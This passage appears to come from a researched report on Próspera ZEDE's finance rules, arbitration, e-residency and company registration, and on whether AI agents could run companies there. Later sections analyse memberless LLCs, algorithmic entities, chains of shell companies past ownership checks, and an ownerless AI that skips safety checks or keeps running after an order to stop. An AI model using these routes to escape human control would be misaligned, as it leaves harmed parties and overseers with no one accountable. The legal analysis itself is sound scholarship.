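Finance is the only industry with a specialised regulator, the Roatán Financial Services Authority. The authority has power over a firm only if the firm's chosen rulebook or insurance policy grants it. Frazee advises that foreign banks may insist on an "incontestably public" regulator, and presents the authority as one because a council committee oversees it. Próspera's *Disclaimer* (2025), however, identifies the authority as a division of North Bay GSP, Inc., the private contractor. The authority has used its powers at least once, ordering the forced liquidation of a bank called Seshat, according to Próspera ZEDE's register of publications.

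### The Próspera Arbitration Center

Most civil disputes go to the Próspera Arbitration Center, a Texas company that the zone has contracted as its default arbitration provider. Arbitration normally requires both sides to agree to it, but in Próspera it can apply even if their contract never mentions it, as the law firm Aceris Law notes in *Arbitration in Próspera* (2026). Under Próspera ZEDE's *Arbitration Statute 2019* (2019), the dispute must be of a type that the zone's law sends to arbitration, and it must arise substantially inside the zone or from rights under its law. Both sides must also have had enough contact with the zone to expect arbitration, at least one must ask for it, and they must not have ruled it out by contract.

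The centre offers two procedures:

- *Private arbitration* requires both sides to agree and pay a surcharge. The respondent generally has 30 days to answer, and the arbitrators should rule within 60 days of the final hearing. The decision is confidential.
- *Public arbitration* works much like a court. For claims of $50,000 or more the centre adapted the rules of the US federal courts, including appeals. The centre is supposed to publish decisions that interpret the zone's law, and they bind later tribunals. Aceris Law could not find a public database of them.

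One arbitrator hears the case unless the parties agree otherwise. If they can't agree on a person, the centre appoints one. Under the statute, the zone's court makes the appointment instead if one of the parties is the centre, the council, the Technical Secretary, the service provider or another arm of the zone. Honduras Próspera Inc. isn't on that list, although its treaty filing names the centre as its affiliate. If a resident sued the company and they couldn't agree on an arbitrator, the company's own affiliate could choose one. The resident could challenge the choice by showing a "real danger of bias". The arbitrators would decide that challenge themselves, subject to review by the zone's court.

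The statute bars ordinary Honduran courts from these disputes except to enforce an award. Abroad, a winner would rely on the New York Convention, a treaty under which countries enforce one another's arbitration awards. Aceris Law warns that a foreign court might question whether the loser in a public case ever consented to arbitration. A signed arbitration clause would remove most of that doubt.

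### An example: automated financial advice

Suppose a company registered in Próspera runs software that tells clients how to invest. Its owner has put in $50,000 and drew a salary of $80,000 last year. The company expects to handle $4 million of clients' money.

The owner first has to find out whether the business is regulated. The finance list includes brokerages and investment funds but doesn't mention advice. But the financial authority has issued a rule on competence in "Credit and Investment Advisory Services", which suggests that it sees advice as part of the industry. The owner could ask for a ruling, but in this example assumes that the business is regulated.

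Próspera Financial Regulation A would place the company under the financial authority. The owner instead chooses Singapore's rules for financial advisers, files a notice with the zone's registry and states the choice in every client contract. Singapore's regulator is not involved, so the company pays an expert to certify that its software would satisfy the Singapore rules.

Frazee's *Finance & Insurance Industry*, a page more than two years old, puts the required insurance cover at $500,000 a year or 7% of the funds handled, whichever is less. For this company that is $280,000. If it buys from the insurer of last resort, the premium can't exceed 1% of the funds, or $40,000. The owner must also swear to a business plan that projects how much client money the company will handle in its first year, and personally guarantee the extra premium if it handles more.

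An e-resident client then loses $300,000 because the software put all of it into one speculative asset. The client files a complaint with the arbitration centre. The contract has no clause on private arbitration, so the case is public and the company has 21 days to answer. Much of the argument would be about whether the advice met Singapore's rules on matching investments to the client. If the company loses, the insurer pays up to $280,000 and the company owes the remaining $20,000, leaving aside costs and any deductible.

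If the owner had chosen no rulebook, the award could have been tripled to $900,000. The policy would pay no more than $280,000, assuming it covers tripled damages. The owner would be personally liable for up to $80,000, the larger of the salary and the investment. The other $540,000 would have to come from the company, and the client would not receive it if the company had no assets. The tripled award could frighten a careful owner, but an owner with a small salary and little invested would risk much less.

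Automated advice also strains the insurance more than human advice usually does, because the limit is annual and one faulty update could give every client the same bad advice on the same day. If fifty clients each lost $20,000, their claims would total $1 million against $280,000 of cover.

A client outside the zone has a further problem, because only cases at the arbitration centre trigger the policy. A judgment from a court in Spain, for example, wouldn't count. Aceris Law's reading of the Agreement of Coexistence suggests that an outsider can accept the agreement's standing offer of arbitration. The client could therefore probably get the insurance money, but only by arbitrating instead of suing at home.

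### Does private lawmaking serve anyone but the promoter?

Próspera defends the system as a "market of regulators". A national agency is a monopoly, so a firm it turns down has nowhere else to go, while a firm in Próspera can look for a better rulebook or another insurer. Próspera claims that a regulated business can reach the market in three to nine months for $50,000 to $300,000, compared with 5 to 15 years and at least $300 million under US federal law. The US figures look like those for a new drug, so they don't show what a financial adviser would save. The general argument is stronger than this comparison. A company that knows Swiss rules can operate under them in Próspera, and a mistake in one rulebook affects only the firms that chose it. Personal liability also gives owners and certifying experts a reason to care about safety that a paid-up licence doesn't.

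There is competition among rulebooks, since firms can choose from dozens and need no approval to pick a foreign one, but there is much less among insurers. As long as firms depend on the insurer of last resort, they face a single gatekeeper, and Próspera's disclaimer lists that insurer, the arbitration centre and the financial authority alongside the zone. Personal liability is also weaker than it sounds, as the adviser's $80,000 shows.

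Critics object mainly to the concentration of power. *A Private Government in Honduras Moves Forward*, an article on the zone's 2019 charter, describes "a highly corporatized model of governance" and calls its internal democracy misleading. The company can block any law, an affiliate supplies the arbitrators, and the contractor shares in the tax revenue. The charter also lets the company lend money to the zone at market interest rates. If officials cause harm through ordinary negligence, damages are normally limited to the greater of the available insurance and an amount based on 15% of the previous year's tax revenue.

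Erick Brimen replies that the company's four seats protect long-term decisions from short-term politics, and that residents will eventually fill the other five. The legal scholar Tom Bell calls the residents' power to repeal rules "corrective democracy". Defenders can also point out that nobody has to join, that contracts may name a different arbitrator, and that residents can sue the zone because it has waived sovereign immunity, which usually protects governments from lawsuits, for their claims.

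These replies are most convincing for a business with a good lawyer, which can write another arbitration body into its contracts and leave if the rules change. They are less convincing for a small client who clicks through the firm's standard terms, or for the villagers next door, who signed nothing. An investor may well want someone on the council who can stop sudden changes in the law, but an independent trustee could do that without profiting from the outcome. The residents' main check is repeal by referendum, which they can't use until there are thousands more of them.

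## How can a foreigner or an AI agent register a company in Próspera?

To register a company in Próspera, a foreigner must first join the zone, usually as an e-resident, and can then file online. Próspera now advertises a way for an AI agent to file, but a human or an existing company probably still has to join the zone first.

### Who can become an e-resident

Próspera ZEDE's *Text of PZ Amended Charter* (2026) defines an e-resident as a person who appears in the zone's personal or entity registry and has a valid agreement with the zone. "Person" includes companies, and Próspera ZEDE accepts applications from both individuals and legal entities. However, an AI system has no obvious way to apply in its own name.

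Frazee's *Overview of (e)Residency* describes three statuses for individuals. A visitor pass is free and allows up to 30 nights in the zone, but its holder can't own land or form a company. E-residency costs $130 a year, allows both, and includes 30 days of physical access. Full residency adds year-round access for the same fee but requires liability insurance. Frazee's *What is the Agreement of Coexistence?* gives a fee of $1,300 for individuals who live in the zone, which is probably an older price.

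An applicant first confirms that they don't come from any of 18 restricted countries, which include China, Russia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Venezuela. The zone's service provider can grant exemptions. The applicant then signs the Agreement of Coexistence, pays a nonrefundable fee, supplies a utility or phone bill as proof of address, scans a government identity document and takes a photo. Approval usually takes one to three days.

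The background check covers Interpol and US sanctions records and includes the identity and money-laundering checks a bank would make. A company that applies must also prove that it exists. Próspera ZEDE's published rules include a clearance procedure for "reputational and social harmony risks", a phrase broad enough to cover someone with a clean record.

These checks verify who is applying, but not who uses the account afterwards. An e-resident could pass them all honestly and then give the login to an AI agent.

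### What an e-resident agrees to

Próspera ZEDE's *Resolution Approving Updated Agreements of Coexistence* (2021) contains the full e-resident contract. The council has since approved revised agreements, so some terms may have changed.

Under the 2021 contract, the annual fee goes to Honduras Próspera Inc., the zone's "Promoter and Organizer", rather than to the zone itself. In return, the company licenses the registries to e-residents. It earns money from every e-resident, human or corporate, so it has a reason to want more of them. E-residents can pay in dollars, Honduran lempiras or several cryptocurrencies. The zone may adjust the fee each year to match the price of a tenth of an ounce of gold. The $130 fee corresponds to gold at $1,300 an ounce, far below its price in recent years, so the zone seems not to have used this power.

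E-residents promise that they haven't engaged in crime or fraud anywhere in the previous ten years, except for traffic offences. When a company signs, the promise also covers its officers and directors. It's unclear whether it would cover an AI system that made the company's decisions but was neither an officer nor a director. Each side also warrants that it has the legal capacity to agree to arbitration, and a program can't truthfully warrant that on its own behalf.

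Disputes go by default to the Próspera Arbitration Center, an affiliate of Próspera's promoter. If an e-resident objects within seven days of notice of the claim, the case moves to the international branch of the American Arbitration Association.

During the first year, the zone can end the contract for any reason with 60 days' notice. After that, it can do so only if the e-resident breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach within 30 days. An e-resident who loses that status can lose access to the registries and normally has to sell any land in the zone within a year. Próspera could therefore cut off a new AI-run firm without proving that the firm had done anything wrong.

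### Which kinds of company the registry accepts

Próspera's *Types of legal entities* lists nine forms:

- limited liability companies (LLCs)
- for-profit corporations
- non-profit corporations
- statutory trusts
- general partnerships
- limited partnerships
- limited liability partnerships
- limited cooperative associations
- unincorporated non-profit associations

Companies formed elsewhere can also register to do business in the zone.

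Most founders of an AI-run firm would probably choose an LLC. Its owners, called members, can arrange its management largely as they like through an operating agreement. Frazee's *Entity Documents* explains that companies keep these agreements privately and don't file them with the registry. The certificate that creates an LLC only has to give the company's name, the address of its main office and the details of its registered agent, a local representative who accepts legal papers. It doesn't have to name a member or manager, whereas a corporation's founding document must at least name its incorporators, the people who set it up.

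A statutory trust, in which trustees manage assets for the benefit of others, is a possible alternative. According to Próspera's *Trusts*, trustees decide by majority vote and can delegate their powers "with proper oversight". A trustee could presumably let an AI system run the daily business under that rule, but would still have to supervise it. The trust's annual report must include contact details for at least one trustee, so it's harder to keep the people involved anonymous than in an LLC.

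The General Service Provider, the zone's private contractor, registers companies. It may ask about owners and managers during the application, but an LLC's founding certificate won't show whether a human or an AI makes the company's decisions.

### Registering a company, step by step

Suppose a software developer in Spain wants an LLC for an online translation business that an AI agent will manage. Frazee, in *Forming an Entity*, sets out the process, which would go roughly like this:

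1. The developer becomes an e-resident, or hires a representative who already has residency.
2. The developer chooses whether the company itself will be an e-resident or a resident. A company needs its own status, separate from its owner's.
3. The developer enters the company's name and office address and picks a registered agent.
4. The developer describes the business, discloses any hazardous activity and, in a regulated industry (which translation isn't), makes a regulatory election.
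5. The developer signs an Agreement of Coexistence for the company, pays and submits the application for approval.

Próspera promises a company in about 24 hours and offers a tutorial on creating one "in 2 minutes". The form may well take two minutes, but the developer's identity check comes first and can take three days.

The advertised set-up price is "from $280", which matches the help pages' fees of $150 for registration and $130 for the company's first year of residency. It excludes the cost of the compulsory registered agent and the developer's own e-residency.

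| Charge | E-resident company | Resident company |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, paid once | $150 | $150 |
| Company's residency, per year | $130 | $130 |
| Liability insurance, per year | Optional | $260 |
| Registered agent, per year | $99–$250 | $99–$250 |
| *First-year cost of the company* | *$379–$530* | *$639–$790* |
| Owner's e-residency, per year | $130 | $130 |
| *First-year cost for a newcomer* | *$509–$660* | *$769–$920* |

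The detailed prices come from help pages that are more than a year old, so a founder should check them against the service provider's official Schedule of Fees. Firms in regulated industries also pay for insurance priced on their risk. An existing foreign company pays $50 to register instead of $150, so its lowest first-year cost is $279.

From the second year, a company also files an annual report, which costs $100 and may not be due every year. Frazee's account of company documents describes it as due each year, but then gives a schedule in which reports after the first are due every second year. Próspera advertises annual fees of $279 without a breakdown. That figure would fit the second schedule, since $130 for residency, $99 for the cheapest agent and $50 for half a report add up to $279.

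According to Narciso's *Entity Maintenance FAQs*, a certificate of good standing costs $25, and so does dissolving the company. The certificate carries a code that links to the company's registry entry, and companies mainly use it to show a bank that they exist. A company can't pause its residency to avoid the yearly fee.

Some founders may register a company mainly for their own tax position. Próspera's Lump Sum Tax Program lets a resident pay a flat $5,000 a year instead of personal income tax. The resident must keep a company in the zone's registry, visit for seven consecutive days and pledge not to be a tax resident anywhere else, a pledge that rules out US citizens. Since the zone taxes only income that arises there, the program's main appeal may be that it lets people claim tax residence somewhere. At Próspera's effective rate of 5%, a person would need $100,000 of local income to owe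 $5,000 in ordinary tax. The program is only for individuals, so an AI-run firm couldn't use it, but the firm's owner could.

### E-resident companies and resident companies

A resident company gets a legal stability guarantee and may operate inside the zone all year. According to the help pages, an e-resident company gets no such guarantee and is limited to 30 days of physical access a year, though it may rent or own property there. A resident company pays only one extra standard charge, $260 for insurance.

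Próspera's advertising doesn't make this difference clear. In its comparison with Delaware and the Cayman Islands, Próspera promises taxes and regulations "contractually guaranteed and immutable for you" without mentioning residency. According to Frazee, the guarantee depends on physical residency, which lets residents keep the laws that applied when they joined. A founder who picks the cheapest option because of the advertisement could therefore later find that the zone is free to change the company's taxes.

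E-residents have some protection against such changes. Under the 2021 contract, the zone must honour its bill of rights as it stood on the day the e-resident signed. This protects basic rights, such as those against the zone's own officials, but doesn't commit the zone to keeping the same tax rate or company code.

The limit on physical access matters less to the translation business, because it has no staff or stock on the island and its AI agent can run on servers anywhere. But Frazee advises that a resident company has the strongest case for being under the zone's tax and regulatory jurisdiction, because only a resident company can operate there all year. The Spanish tax authority might ask why a company whose owner, customers and servers are all outside Honduras should count as a Próspera business. Resident status would help the company answer, though a permit to operate in the zone all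 year doesn't prove that the company operates there.

Most owners of an AI-run firm would do better to pay the extra $260. The insurance also gives anyone the firm harms some chance of compensation. The value of the stability guarantee depends on the zone's survival, and Próspera itself warns of "significant legal uncertainty" over its residences, registries and legal entities.

### What Próspera offers AI agents

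Próspera's *A jurisdiction for AI agents* promises agents "legal personality, not personhood". Lawyers often use the two terms interchangeably, since a legal person is anything that has legal personality. Próspera probably means that agents will get some practical legal standing but not the rights of a human being.

The announcement describes that standing in two inconsistent ways. It first raises the prospect of agents that own companies, hold records and enter agreements, which would require the agent itself to have legal personality. It then says that an agent acts "through Próspera-formed entities" and gets "a legal envelope, not a legal claim". Under this description, the company is the legal person and the agent is software it uses.

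The difference would matter if the translation business earned $50,000 and the developer then closed it. An agent that owned the LLC would have a claim to whatever remained after the debts, but if it only worked through the LLC, that money would go to the developer. So far, Próspera has opened only the arrangement in which agents work through an LLC without owning it.

Company formation is the only function open to agents. An agent can form a company through Próspera's API, an interface that lets a program send information to the registry without using the website. Próspera also supplies a command-line tool, which a programmer or agent controls with text commands. A third option connects the registry to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can then look up companies, draft applications and read the documentation from inside a programmer's usual software.

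The lookup function could also help agents that never form a company. An agent about to pay a supplier could enter the supplier's registry number and see whether the company is active. That would confirm that the supplier is registered, but not that it is honest or that a court elsewhere would recognise it.

Próspera promises to add more functions as its policy and infrastructure develop. For now, an agent can create a company through this path but can't handle all of its dealings with the registry. The service is incomplete for human users too. Narciso lists changes of registered agent and amendments to company documents as "coming soon", and people who want a certificate have to ask support staff through a chat window.

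### Whose name goes on the application?

The announcement refers programmers to separate developer documentation. It doesn't itself specify whose identity an agent files under, who signs the Agreement of Coexistence or who the registry records as the owner. The rest of the system suggests that the agent acts on behalf of a human, or a company with a human representative.

The command-line tool starts with a login and saves the user's credentials. Ordinary registry accounts belong to people who have shown a passport and taken a photo of themselves, and Frazee describes company documents as something "a resident" files. If agents use the same accounts, they file under their users' identities, much as accounting software submits a tax return for a business owner. The user would then be the signer, even if the agent wrote the whole application.

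Próspera also promises that agents will go through the same checks as a human principal (the person an agent acts for). The checks cover identity, sanctions and beneficial ownership, and leave an audit trail. A truthful declaration of beneficial ownership would have to name a human. The announcement doesn't describe a special identity for agents, though Próspera may have designed one.

A company still needs a human after registration. According to Narciso, only an active resident representative can manage a company through the registry, and the original representative can leave only when another resident takes over. If the representative's residency lapses, the company stays on the register at first, but nobody can get into its account to file reports or taxes, and the company may eventually lose its own residency. An AI-run firm could therefore fail because its founder lost interest and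 left a $130 e-residency unpaid, even if the AI was running the business well.

It is less clear whether a company can form other companies. Companies can be residents, so the developer's LLC might be able to act as the founder or representative of a second LLC, which could found a third. The developer would have passed the identity checks only once, when forming the first LLC. At the minimum of $379 each, an agent with $10,000 could pay for 26 e-resident companies. If the developer's record was clean, a sanctions check would find nothing wrong with any of them. A beneficial ownership check should lead back to the developer, but only if the registry follows the chain of companies and the answers it receives are true.

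There is no documented case of an AI agent forming a Próspera company through this path. The announcement includes example commands for the tools, but no customer names or count of companies formed. The command-line tool in those examples is version 0.1.0, which usually indicates an early release.

### Does Próspera's law mention AI agents?

The zone's rules for registering people and companies are much older than the offer to AI agents. Próspera ZEDE's *Statutory Enactments* dates both the Entity Registry Statute and the Personal Registry Statute to September 2019. No title in that list, or in the zone's list of more recent rules, mentions AI agents. A general rule could still cover them, but Próspera doesn't cite one in its announcement.

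A resident who can fill in the registration form by hand can probably have a program fill it in, and this may not need a new rule because the result is an ordinary company. Letting an AI agent own the company would be a bigger change, because Honduras's organic law opened the zones only to natural and legal persons. The zone's council could pass a rule recognising AI owners, but it would have to explain how the rule fitted with that law, from which the council claims its own powers.

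National rules on ownership are also becoming stricter. *Honduras approves transparency and centralized beneficial ownership registry law*, from the legal directory publisher Chambers, describes a new law that creates a central register of beneficial owners. The law covers Honduran companies, trusts and foreign companies registered to operate in Honduras, and it counts any natural person who directly or indirectly holds at least 25% of the capital as an owner. Próspera could argue that its companies are exempt, because the organic law applied only a short list of national laws to the zones. If Honduras applied the new law there anyway, the Spanish developer could comply by registering as the owner of the translation business, but a company owned entirely by an AI agent would have no human shareholder to register.

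## Could an AI run a Próspera company with no human in control?

An AI can manage a Próspera company as long as the human owner goes along with its decisions. It is harder to say whether the AI could keep the company after the last human left. American company lawyers have debated this since 2014, and their debate is relevant because Próspera adapted much of its company law from American models.

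### Bayern's memberless company

The idea comes from Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Bayern observed that Bitcoin lets software do business on its own account, without relying on a bank or a human's finances. The software still lacked legal standing, which Bayern proposed to supply through an LLC with no members.

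The argument starts from an ordinary feature of contracts. Two farmers can agree that one will pay the other $100 on any day when a rain gauge stays empty. The gauge has no rights, yet its reading decides who owes money. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, generalised the point: a contract can give legal effect to any state of an algorithm that people can observe. An LLC's operating agreement can therefore bind the company to do whatever a program's output directs. The technique has four steps:

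1. A human forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The human adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a particular algorithm directs, for example in setting prices and paying suppliers.
3. The agreement provides that the company will continue without members, and gives nobody the power to change these terms.
4. The human withdraws. The company still exists and owns its assets, and the agreement still binds it.

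The AI never becomes a legal person or a formal manager. The company holds all the rights, and the AI's output determines how the company uses them. Bayern's book chapter *In the Company of Robots* (2021) applies the technique to any software, so even a short script that reinvests every payment would work.

Most of the legal doubt concerns the fourth step. Many US states have based their LLC laws on a model text, the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014), under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But the act lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change, and the 90-day rule isn't on the list. Bayern treats it as a default that the founder can switch off in advance.

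### Would a court accept it?

The uniform act's wording gives critics some support. It defines an operating agreement as an agreement of all the members, or of the sole member, so a judge could hold that the agreement lapses once there are none. But the act also makes the agreement binding on the company itself, and contracts often outlast the people who signed them. If a company has no members, the act lets the last member's legal representative, or someone chosen by the people entitled to the company's payouts, wind it up. These rules suggest that the drafters saw having no members as an emergency, but they don't prove that a founder can't plan for it.

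Agency law, which determines when one party's acts bind another, raises a different difficulty. Powell points out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that both the principal and the agent must be persons, so software can't legally be a company's agent. This probably matters less than it seems, because a court could treat an AI's offers as offers the company makes with its own equipment. A vending machine isn't an agent either, but the company that owns it has to honour the sales it makes.

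Other critics expect judges to block the arrangement even if the statute permits it. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern describes and rejects three reasons they give: the result is too far outside legal experience, courts will fear that robots might take over the world, and law exists to promote human rights. In a post on an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether a memberless company differs from one with thousands of members who may act only unanimously, since no human effectively controls either. Bayern adds that a court would achieve little by insisting on at least one member if a contract barred that member from changing anything.

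The comparison is good on day-to-day control, but the two kinds of company differ in court. Under the uniform act, any member can ask a judge to dissolve a company whose business is almost entirely unlawful, and the operating agreement can't take that right away. One unhappy member among the thousands could use that right, while a memberless company has nobody who can.

### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepts that Bayern's technique works and finds it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki uses the title term for any legal entity with no human controller, including both ownerless firms and firms whose humans exist only on paper. LoPucki expects such entities to do best at first in crime, terrorism and other antisocial work, where they have their greatest advantage over companies that humans control. A company also gives the algorithm an identity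 to trade under, so a supplier who receives a signed order has no reason to suspect that no human is involved.

LoPucki argues that four features of company law make algorithmic control hard to prevent. Algorithms can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, so a ban on memberless LLCs would leave plenty of alternatives. Companies can move to a different legal system quickly and cheaply. Governments, above all in the United States, can't tell who controls the companies they register. Finally, jurisdictions compete for registrations, so one that banned algorithmic control would mainly send business elsewhere.

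In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), Bayern agrees that prevention would be difficult because there are many jurisdictions and many ways for an organiser to reach the same result. Courts usually apply the law of a company's home registry to its internal arrangements (the internal affairs doctrine), so he expects memberless companies to be able to operate elsewhere once one jurisdiction allows them.

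Próspera closely fits the last part of LoPucki's argument. According to Erick Brimen, it had formed 483 legal entities by March 2026, up 140% in a year. Its promoter earns fees from them. Próspera fits the third feature less well because it promises to check beneficial ownership.

The prediction about crime is harder to assess. Criminals can already hide behind shell companies with hired owners, so the extra advantage of an algorithmic entity is that police have nobody to arrest and no accomplice to turn into a witness. That would help a drug seller much more than a fraudster who needs a bank account, since banks usually want a human name.

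### What Próspera's company law probably allows

Próspera ZEDE's list of statutes includes a law on the company registry but no separate companies act. The rules on LLCs seem to be in the Roatán Common Law Code, since the zone has published amendments to that code's deadlines for dissolving companies administratively.

According to FEE's *Tom W. Bell*, the code draws on Ulex, an "open source" collection of laws that Bell created. In *Decentralized Law in Practice*, Bell confirms that the code uses Ulex's substantive rules, which for companies come from the Uniform Law Commission. Frazee's list of what a Próspera LLC certificate contains supports this, since it matches the uniform act item by item.

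The uniform act is therefore the best guide to Próspera's LLC law, but Frazee mentions "some important improvements" to the American texts, and any of them could affect an AI-run firm.

| Question | Uniform act | Evidence from Próspera |
|---|---|---|
| Must a member be human? | No, but a member must be a legal person | The zone accepts companies as residents |
| Must a manager be human? | No, but a manager must be a legal person | An LLC certificate doesn't name the manager |
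| Must a registered agent be human? | No | The five agents advertised in the registry are all LLCs |
| May one company manage another? | Yes | An LLC is trustee of the zone's own revenue |
| Can a company last without members? | For 90 days; longer only if the operating agreement can override the limit | No published rule settles it |
| Must the founding document name the owner? | No | The certificate doesn't, but the registry can ask privately |

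The agents in the third row come from Frazee's *Available Registered Agents on ePróspera*. The act's definition of a person ends with "any other legal or commercial entity", but this is a weak basis for counting an AI that trades all day as a person. Everything else in the definition can already hold rights, and the Honduran organic law opened the zones only to natural and legal persons. An AI could still do a manager's work, but someone else would have to hold the title of manager.

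None of this is a problem for a human-owned firm. The Spanish developer with the online translation business would be the LLC's member and manager, and the AI would be software the company uses. An essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021) calls businesses that use AI only as a tool "Traditional Plus", and distinguishes them from businesses where AI coordinates the work and rewards the people who do it. The uniform act doesn't distinguish between the two, so the developer could move from the first kind to the second without filing anything.

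A firm whose humans hold their positions only on paper would also satisfy the formal rules, because the rules require a human manager but not that the manager decide anything. The legal risk comes later, because the uniform act forbids a manager from acting with gross negligence or recklessness, and a nominee who signs everything the AI drafts without reading it may be doing so. The nominee owes that duty mainly to the company and its members, so if the founder wanted a passive nominee, nobody is likely to complain until the company fails and someone takes over its claims on behalf of creditors. The nominee could also get into trouble for falsely declaring to the registry that they ultimately control the company.

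The ownerless firm depends on the 90-day rule. An arbitrator who favoured freedom of contract could read the code as Bayern reads the uniform act, and that reading might suit a zone that lets businesses choose their own regulations. Another arbitrator could object that the registry's ownership checks make no sense for a company without an owner. Annual reports might also be a practical obstacle. If an LLC's report has a line for a member or manager, as a trust's has for a trustee, an ownerless firm would have to leave it blank.

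A founder who leaves the company may still have a financial interest in it. Under the uniform act, a member who withdraws loses the right to take part in management but keeps the right to any payouts. If the company then has no members, the holders of a majority of the payout rights can admit a new one within the 90 days. A founder who kept those rights could therefore make a human a member again.

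The same rules apply when a sole owner dies. Membership ends at death, and the heirs have 90 days to admit a new member. If they don't know the company exists, it dissolves by default while the AI goes on taking orders and paying for servers. Ownerless firms may well arise more often this way than through Bayern's technique, which requires planning.

Two companies could also own each other. Each would have a member that is a legal person, so the 90-day period would never begin, and the uniform act has no express rule against mutual ownership. A court might treat the pair as a single company with no members. An ownership check should also flag the arrangement, since tracing the owners would lead back to the same two companies and never to a human.

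### Who answers for $2 million of damage?

Suppose the translation company has $50,000 in assets and a liability policy that pays up to $100,000 (all figures here are invented). Its AI translates the manual for a bottling machine and changes a pressure limit of 6 bar to 60. A bottling plant in Portugal follows the manual, and the machine bursts, causing $2 million of damage. The plant brings its claim to the Próspera Arbitration Center, because the insurance covers only cases heard there, and wins the full amount.

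The plant first needs the company to withdraw the manual before another machine bursts. If a human owns the firm, it is clear who should receive the tribunal's order. The developer can correct the manual or switch off the AI, and a court that enforces the order can punish a refusal. A nominee manager has the same legal powers but may not have the passwords needed to carry out the order.

An ownerless firm would receive the order through its registered agent, which only passes on legal papers. The AI might comply, and a well-designed one probably would. If it didn't, the plant would have to rely on outsiders, for example by asking a court to order the hosting company to shut down the servers. The uniform act lets a registrar dissolve a company for failing to pay its fees, file reports or keep a registered agent, but not for causing an accident. Próspera could try to end the company's residency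 for breach of contract. None of these measures would necessarily stop the software, which could keep running on another server.

Suppose the developer has $600,000 in personal savings and the nominee has $40,000. Owners and managers don't owe an LLC's debts merely because of their position, but they must pay for their own negligence. Letting an AI translate safety limits with nobody checking them might count as negligence.

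| Source of payment | Human-owned firm | Firm with paper humans | Ownerless firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's assets | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Insurance | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Human found personally at fault | $600,000 | $40,000 | None |
| *Total* | *$750,000* | *$190,000* | *$150,000* |
| *Share of the damage* | *37.5%* | *9.5%* | *7.5%* |

If the tribunal found no personal fault, the plant would recover 7.5% in every case, unless the company was an e-resident that had skipped the optional insurance, in which case it would recover 2.5%. The plant could also sue the machine's maker for printing the manual without checking it, or the person who set up the ownerless firm. The claim against that person would be harder to prove the longer ago they had left.

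Próspera's uncertain legal status could increase what a human owner has to pay. After the Supreme Court's ruling, Colindres raised the risk that Próspera companies could lose their limited liability towards outsiders. If that happened, the company could still make contracts and sue, but the developer could owe the remaining $1.85 million without having been careless. Colindres suggests that companies with many outside customers set up a subsidiary elsewhere to deal with them. The zone's promoter is unlikely to contribute, because Próspera disclaims responsibility for losses arising from the ruling. The ownerless firm would be no worse off, since it has no owner to pursue.

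Regulated businesses that operate without a rulebook face triple damages and personal liability, but neither would close this gap. An ownerless LLC may have no owner, director or officer to hold liable. Tripling the award to $6 million wouldn't help the plant, because the company can't pay the original $2 million.

A firm with few assets also has less reason to be careful. Suppose the accident had a 2% chance of happening in any year, and an engineer could have prevented it by checking the translations for $10,000 a year. The expected damage is $40,000 a year, so the checks are worth their cost. A human owner who expects to be found at fault has $650,000 at risk, including the company's assets. The owner's expected loss is $13,000 a year, so the owner would pay for the checks. The ownerless firm can lose only its $50,000, an expected loss of $1,000 a year, so an AI that cared only about the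 company's balance would skip them.

The insurer would do little to change this. It stands to lose $100,000 and expects to pay out $2,000 a year, which is too little to justify insisting on a $10,000 precaution. An insurer that covered the whole $2 million would have reason to insist on it.

### Registering the agent as well as the company

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, proposes to deal with the problem by registering AI agents themselves. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, argues that contract, tort and agency law work only if people can identify who acted, trace what caused the harm, establish who authorised it and find money to pay for it. AI agents can defeat all four, and Werbach calls the result an accountability gap. The proposed register has three tiers:

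- *Basic registration* gives each agent a unique identifier, so that the legal system can see it.
- *Standard registration* creates a new kind of legal object with defined attributes. It comes with legal protections, which are meant to persuade people to register voluntarily.
- *Full registration* requires a surety bond, which is money set aside to pay claims. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, holds the bond. The agent must also adopt a Ricardian contract, a legal text that software can read as well, for settling disputes.

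Werbach borrows limited liability from company law as an incentive to register, and keeps veil-piercing, by which a court makes the people behind a company pay its debts, as a penalty for abuse. Insurers could use the register to see which agents had caused losses and set prices accordingly, and cheaper cover would give careful operators another reason to register. Werbach expects this cycle to sustain itself without a government mandate.

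In the bottling case, basic registration would help the plant prove which agent had produced the faulty manual. A bond of $250,000 would raise the ownerless firm's total payment from $150,000 to $400,000, or 20% of the damage, but the plant would still bear most of the loss. Veil-piercing would add nothing, because the firm has no owner to hold liable. The plant would have to rely on the bond and the insurance, so the size of the bond matters far more for this kind of firm than for one with a solvent owner.

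A voluntary register would also miss the entities that worry LoPucki most, since a criminal operator has no use for a traceable identifier. Customers, insurers and payment companies could partly fill this gap by refusing to deal with unregistered agents. It is uncertain whether they would, because checking a register takes time and an unregistered agent that posts no bond can charge less.

It is also unclear what one registration would cover. A program can run as a thousand copies, and its operator can change the underlying model overnight. *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each thing an AI does to a human principal, so that the law can hold that human accountable. "Thick" identification sorts AIs into lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can influence the AIs directly. The article proposes an "algorithmic corporation",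 or A-corp, which AIs run and humans own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, much as an LLC does.

An A-corp has a human owner by design, so a company with no members would not qualify. Próspera's path for AI agents is fairly close to the A-corp model, because the registry promises to apply the same ownership checks to them as to human applicants. But the registry identifies companies and residents, not the AI running a company. If a developer replaced the AI the day after an accident, the LLC's certificate would look the same.

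Próspera could ask for an agent's identifier on its registration form at almost no cost. Requiring a bond would be harder. Registering a company there costs a few hundred dollars, and a bond big enough to matter to the bottling plant would cost hundreds of times as much, so many founders would go to a registry that didn't require one.

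## How did Honduras abolish the zones, and why does Próspera still operate?

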